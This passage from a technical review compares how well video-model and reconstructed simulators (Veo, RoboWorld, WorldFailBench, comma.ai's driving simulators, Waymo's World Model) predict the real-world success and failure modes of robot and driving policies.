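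The full simulation also helped in deciding when to stop training. One policy's success at packing the toy peaked after 5,000 training steps and had dropped sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and in reality. The exact rates sometimes differed, partly because there were few attempts. With 20 attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points.

It is not clear why these policies needed no preparation when the PolaRiS policies did. Colour correction may have been enough, or the task may have been easier because each policy had learned to do one job at one table, whereas PolaRiS tested general-purpose policies in new places.

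### Google DeepMind's Veo simulator

A video model can show a new situation without anyone scanning it or specifying its physics. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 on a large set of robot recordings to predict what four cameras would see, given their current images and the robot's future poses. They then used it to test eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials.

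The first comparison used 80 combinations of scene and instruction similar to the training data. The policies acted in the generated world for eight seconds, and people judged whether each attempt succeeded. The model ranked the policies accurately, and the success rates it predicted had a strong linear relationship with the real ones. All eight policies were versions of the same one, which makes them harder to rank than unrelated policies. But the predicted rates were lower than the real ones, so a developer couldn't use them directly to estimate how often a robot would succeed.

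The researchers next used an image editor to put a coloured cloth behind the task, add a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or introduce an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. A second version of Veo filled in the other camera views. The team also recreated the edited scenes with real objects as closely as they could. For their best policy, the model correctly predicted that the distractions would hurt performance least and a new object would hurt it most, with a new background in between. Across these changes, r was 0.86 and MMRV was 0.06.

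The videos also showed why the policy failed with new objects. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana. A developer could respond by collecting more training data with unfamiliar objects. The model was less useful for deciding which policy handled new objects best, because all of them did badly and their scores were close.

Generated scenes are especially useful when a real test would be dangerous. In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand while following the instruction to grab a red block. In another, it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. The team recreated these situations with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. They give examples but no count, so it is unclear how many of the dangers in the generated videos were false alarms or how many real dangers the videos missed.

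Contact remained difficult to simulate, particularly with small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Choromanski and colleagues also describe simulating longer attempts, of a minute or more, as an unsolved problem.

### A video model for a single table

Small models can also generate worlds. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, trained a separate small model for each task. For each task, one person spent about six hours recording about 600 episodes of moving the robot around and playing with the objects. The model for grasping a mug is 176 MB and generates images of 128 by 128 pixels. It runs at 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card and stays stable for more than ten minutes.

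The team compared four types of policy, at several stages of training, on pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope, placing a mug on a plate and sweeping up small pieces. Each policy started from the same 20 arrangements in both worlds. Scores in the two worlds had a strong positive correlation on all four tasks. Scores in the model were slightly too high on every task except pushing the block, while Veo's were too low, so developers can't apply one standard correction to video models.

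Each of these models learns dynamics, but from one robot, one camera set-up and one group of objects. In the first section's table, they would be in the bottom row but much closer to the left column than Genie 3 is. The 20 starting arrangements were also within the range covered by the training data. The result therefore shows that a video model can be a good substitute for a particular tabletop that its developers have recorded thoroughly, but it doesn't test whether the model would work in a new kitchen.

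Wang and colleagues also had people control the simulated robot to record demonstrations, then trained policies on these alone and tested them on several tasks. Two types of policy scored about as well as they did after training on real demonstrations. One scored 87.9% with 100 simulated demonstrations and 90.3% with 100 real ones, and the other scored 76.2% and 73.6%. But π0.5 scored 73.1% with simulated demonstrations, compared with 88.8% with real ones.

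### RoboWorld and the public ranking

The highest correlation so far comes from a video model tested in many places. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) adapted a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 using the Droid recordings. They gave it the first images from real RoboArena tests and had eight policies act in the generated world for 30 seconds at a time. Over 4,186 attempts, the average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena ranking. The Spearman correlation, which considers only the order of the policies, was 0.970. The evaluation took about 100 hours on one H100 processor.

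PolaRiS reached r = 0.98 against the same public ranking, so a generated world can now match a reconstructed one on this measure. But RoboWorld started from images of the actual RoboArena tests and covered hundreds of situations, while PolaRiS used six scenes of its own. The policies also ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high r easier to get.

Jeon and colleagues improved the video model by training it on a mix of frames it had partly denoised itself and real frames with added noise. In a smaller experiment, training only on the model's own output gave plausible videos, but the robot in them followed its commands less accurately. This is probably because the recorded result of an action no longer matches the starting point once the model has moved the object somewhere else.

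The scoring method was important too. A general-purpose vision-language model, GPT-4o, judged each video on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Score | What happens in the video |
|---|---|
| 5 | The robot completes the task |
| 4 | It handles the right object but doesn't finish, or the video becomes unrealistic while it is handling the object |
| 3 | The video becomes unrealistic at first contact |
| 2 | The robot approaches the object without handling it |
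| 1 | The video becomes unrealistic during the approach |
| 0 | Anything else |

This scale does not penalize the policy when an error in the video model makes an object vanish. Using a simple success rate lowered r from 0.989 to 0.901. With the full scale but a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, r was 0.944. These correlations are still high, but the 0.989 depends partly on how the policies were scored.

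On this scale, a policy can earn three or four points for reaching the right object, even if the model then fails to predict the result of the contact. Good policies reach the right object more often, so the scores can still rank policies well. The correlation r is therefore weak evidence that the model correctly predicts what a push will do. Jeon and colleagues say that keeping objects consistent during long contact is still a challenge.

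They also edited the starting images to look like places such as a spacecraft, a mine and a nuclear facility. Scores in these edited scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena ranking, so the new backgrounds barely changed the ranking. But nobody tested the robots in a real mine, so the result doesn't show which policy would work best there.

### Right outcome, wrong failure

A developer can't tell from success rates what to fix. Suppose a robot drops the mug after lifting it, while the video model shows it reaching for the wrong mug. Both attempts count as failures, but a developer might respond to the first by improving the grip and to the second by training the policy to identify objects. Most benchmarks of this kind, including WorldArena, compare only the outcomes.

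*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also compared the failures. Its main test used 20 two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, which served as the reference. Five policies made 50 attempts at each task in the simulator and in each of seven video models. Experts labelled every failure as a planning error, such as choosing the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the correct object, and recorded the stage of the task at which it happened.

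The table gives correlations across the five policies, calculated separately for each task and then averaged. The last column is the average error in how often each type of failure occurred. The first row comes from a second run of the reference simulator.

| | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failure stages | Error in failure types, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, second run | 0.942 | 0.903 | 6.1 |
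| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 | 15.9 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 | 18.4 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 | 17.1 |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 | 21.1 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 | 23.6 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 | 33.5 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 | 22.4 |

DW05 predicted fairly well which policies would succeed more often, but gave almost no indication of where each would fail. The other six were poor at predicting even which policies would succeed more often. In a task where the robot sorts blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of its reference attempts and failed while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, these rates were 6% and 46%, which would lead a developer to work on the wrong part of the task.

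These correlations are far below RoboWorld's, partly because the two studies average in different ways. RoboWorld combines results from hundreds of situations before comparing the policies, so errors in different tasks can cancel out. Jeon and colleagues found that their correlation rose as they added trials. WorldFailBench compares policies within each task, where errors have less chance to cancel. The combined comparison suits a developer choosing the best general policy, but one preparing a robot for a single job needs agreement within that task. The simulator's second run agreed closely with its first, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the low correlations.

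The team also looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy fail. They found 60 pairs of nearby conditions in RoboTwin where the success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, then checked the differences with new runs. In one pair, a policy succeeded in every attempt with a bottle turned to −60 degrees and in none with it turned to −80 degrees. Of the seven video models, four predicted that the policy would do better at −80 degrees, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

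Across all the pairs and models, 95.2% of the predicted differences were too small. The choice of pairs explains some of this, since a model can hardly exaggerate a drop from 100% to 0%. But the models also often got the direction wrong. The best model for each kind of change identified the worse condition in 68.5% of pairs for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size. A developer who relied on these models could conclude that a policy tolerates changes that in fact make it fail.

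It is not known whether reconstructed worlds would do better on these tests. Jain and colleagues recorded how far each attempt progressed, but they compared overall scores and didn't check whether the failures happened at the same stages. WorldFailBench's main test also used a simulator as its reference, though the team ran a smaller test with a real humanoid robot.

### Learning to drive in two simulated worlds

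The driver-assistance company comma.ai trained driving policies in both reconstructed and generated worlds. A policy that only imitates recorded drivers has trouble recovering from its own mistakes, because those drivers seldom drift towards the edge of the lane. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained policies in a simulated world that responds to the policy's steering.

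The first simulator estimates the depth of every pixel in a recorded frame, places the pixels in 3D and draws them from a slightly different camera position. A program then fills in the gaps. This method, called reprojection, is simpler than fitting a splat because it uses the depth of one or a few frames instead of fitting one representation to all the frames. Its results are therefore not a test of splats, although the two methods share several problems.

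Goff and colleagues list the main limits of reprojection:

- The range is short. The team typically keeps the camera within 4 metres of the recorded position, which is especially restrictive for speeding up and braking.
- Other drivers don't react to the simulated car.
- Depth estimates contain errors, and the program has to invent whatever was hidden in the original frame.
- Reflections and headlights don't change correctly with the viewpoint, which is most noticeable at night.
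- The policy learns to exploit the artefacts, as described in the section on errors.

To reduce the last problem, the team added noise to the features that the policy receives from its image network. The noise limits these features to about 700 bits per frame, so less of the fine detail that reveals an artefact can reach the policy.

The second simulator is a 500-million-parameter video model trained on 400,000 one-minute recordings of driving. It receives the last two seconds of video, the car's next position and a one-second clip from later in the same recording. The later clip gives the model a destination, so it can also calculate how a human driver would steer back to the recorded route, and the policy learns from this steering.

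Looking ahead to a later clip is useful for training but makes the model unsuitable for predicting consequences. In one example, the model turned a traffic light green so the generated video led up to the later clip. The colour came from footage of what happened later, which nobody would have when predicting what will happen next.

Goff and colleagues tested the policies in MetaDrive, a separate driving simulator. The last row shows the difference between each policy's planned path and the human driver's path in 1,500 held-out recordings, so lower is better.

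| | Imitation only | Trained with reprojection | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned to a good position in the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completed a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Error in planned path | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The policy that only imitated drivers matched the recordings best but drove worst, so anyone choosing by a test on fixed recordings would have picked the wrong policy. Both simulators solved the problem about equally well, since a difference of one lane change is too small to favour either.

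The company also released both policies to users of openpilot, its driver-assistance software. The figures cover about two months of driving by 500 users. The policies controlled only the steering, and a conventional cruise control handled the speed.

| | Trained with reprojection | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 47,047 | 40,026 |
| Share of driving time with the system on | 27.63% | 29.92% |
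| Share of distance with the system on | 48.10% | 52.49% |

Drivers used the second policy slightly more, and both were good enough for everyday use. But the share of driving with the system on also depends on the roads and on people's habits, and Goff and colleagues don't say they assigned the policies to drivers at random. So the figures don't show that training in the world model made the policy better.

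To test how well the world model followed steering, Goff and colleagues separately commanded a smooth shift of half a metre to the left or right over five seconds. Averaged over 1,500 runs, the car in the generated video moved in the right direction but not as far as commanded. Reprojection would have moved the camera by exactly half a metre, which is well within its useful range. Reprojection, the simpler method, therefore follows the steering more accurately for small corrections within a lane, while a world model is more useful when the car has to leave the recorded path.

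### Waymo's claim about new routes

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, made that argument in February 2026 when it introduced the Waymo World Model. It built the model on Genie 3 and trained it further to generate laser-scanner data as well as camera images. Engineers can replay a recorded drive along a different route, move other vehicles, or add a rare event such as a tornado by describing it. According to the company, simulations made from Gaussian splats suffer "visual breakdowns" when the new route differs too much from the recorded one, while its own model remains realistic and consistent.

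Waymo published no figures to support this comparison. The first half of the claim agrees with the measurements in the section on fitting. The second half is harder to assess because the model may show a convincing row of parked cars where the real street had a driveway with a van pulling out.

Waymo says engineers can use the model to ask whether a Waymo car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. The answer depends on how the other driver would have responded. Waymo could check the model's generated reactions against those of real drivers in similar situations, but its announcement reports no such test.
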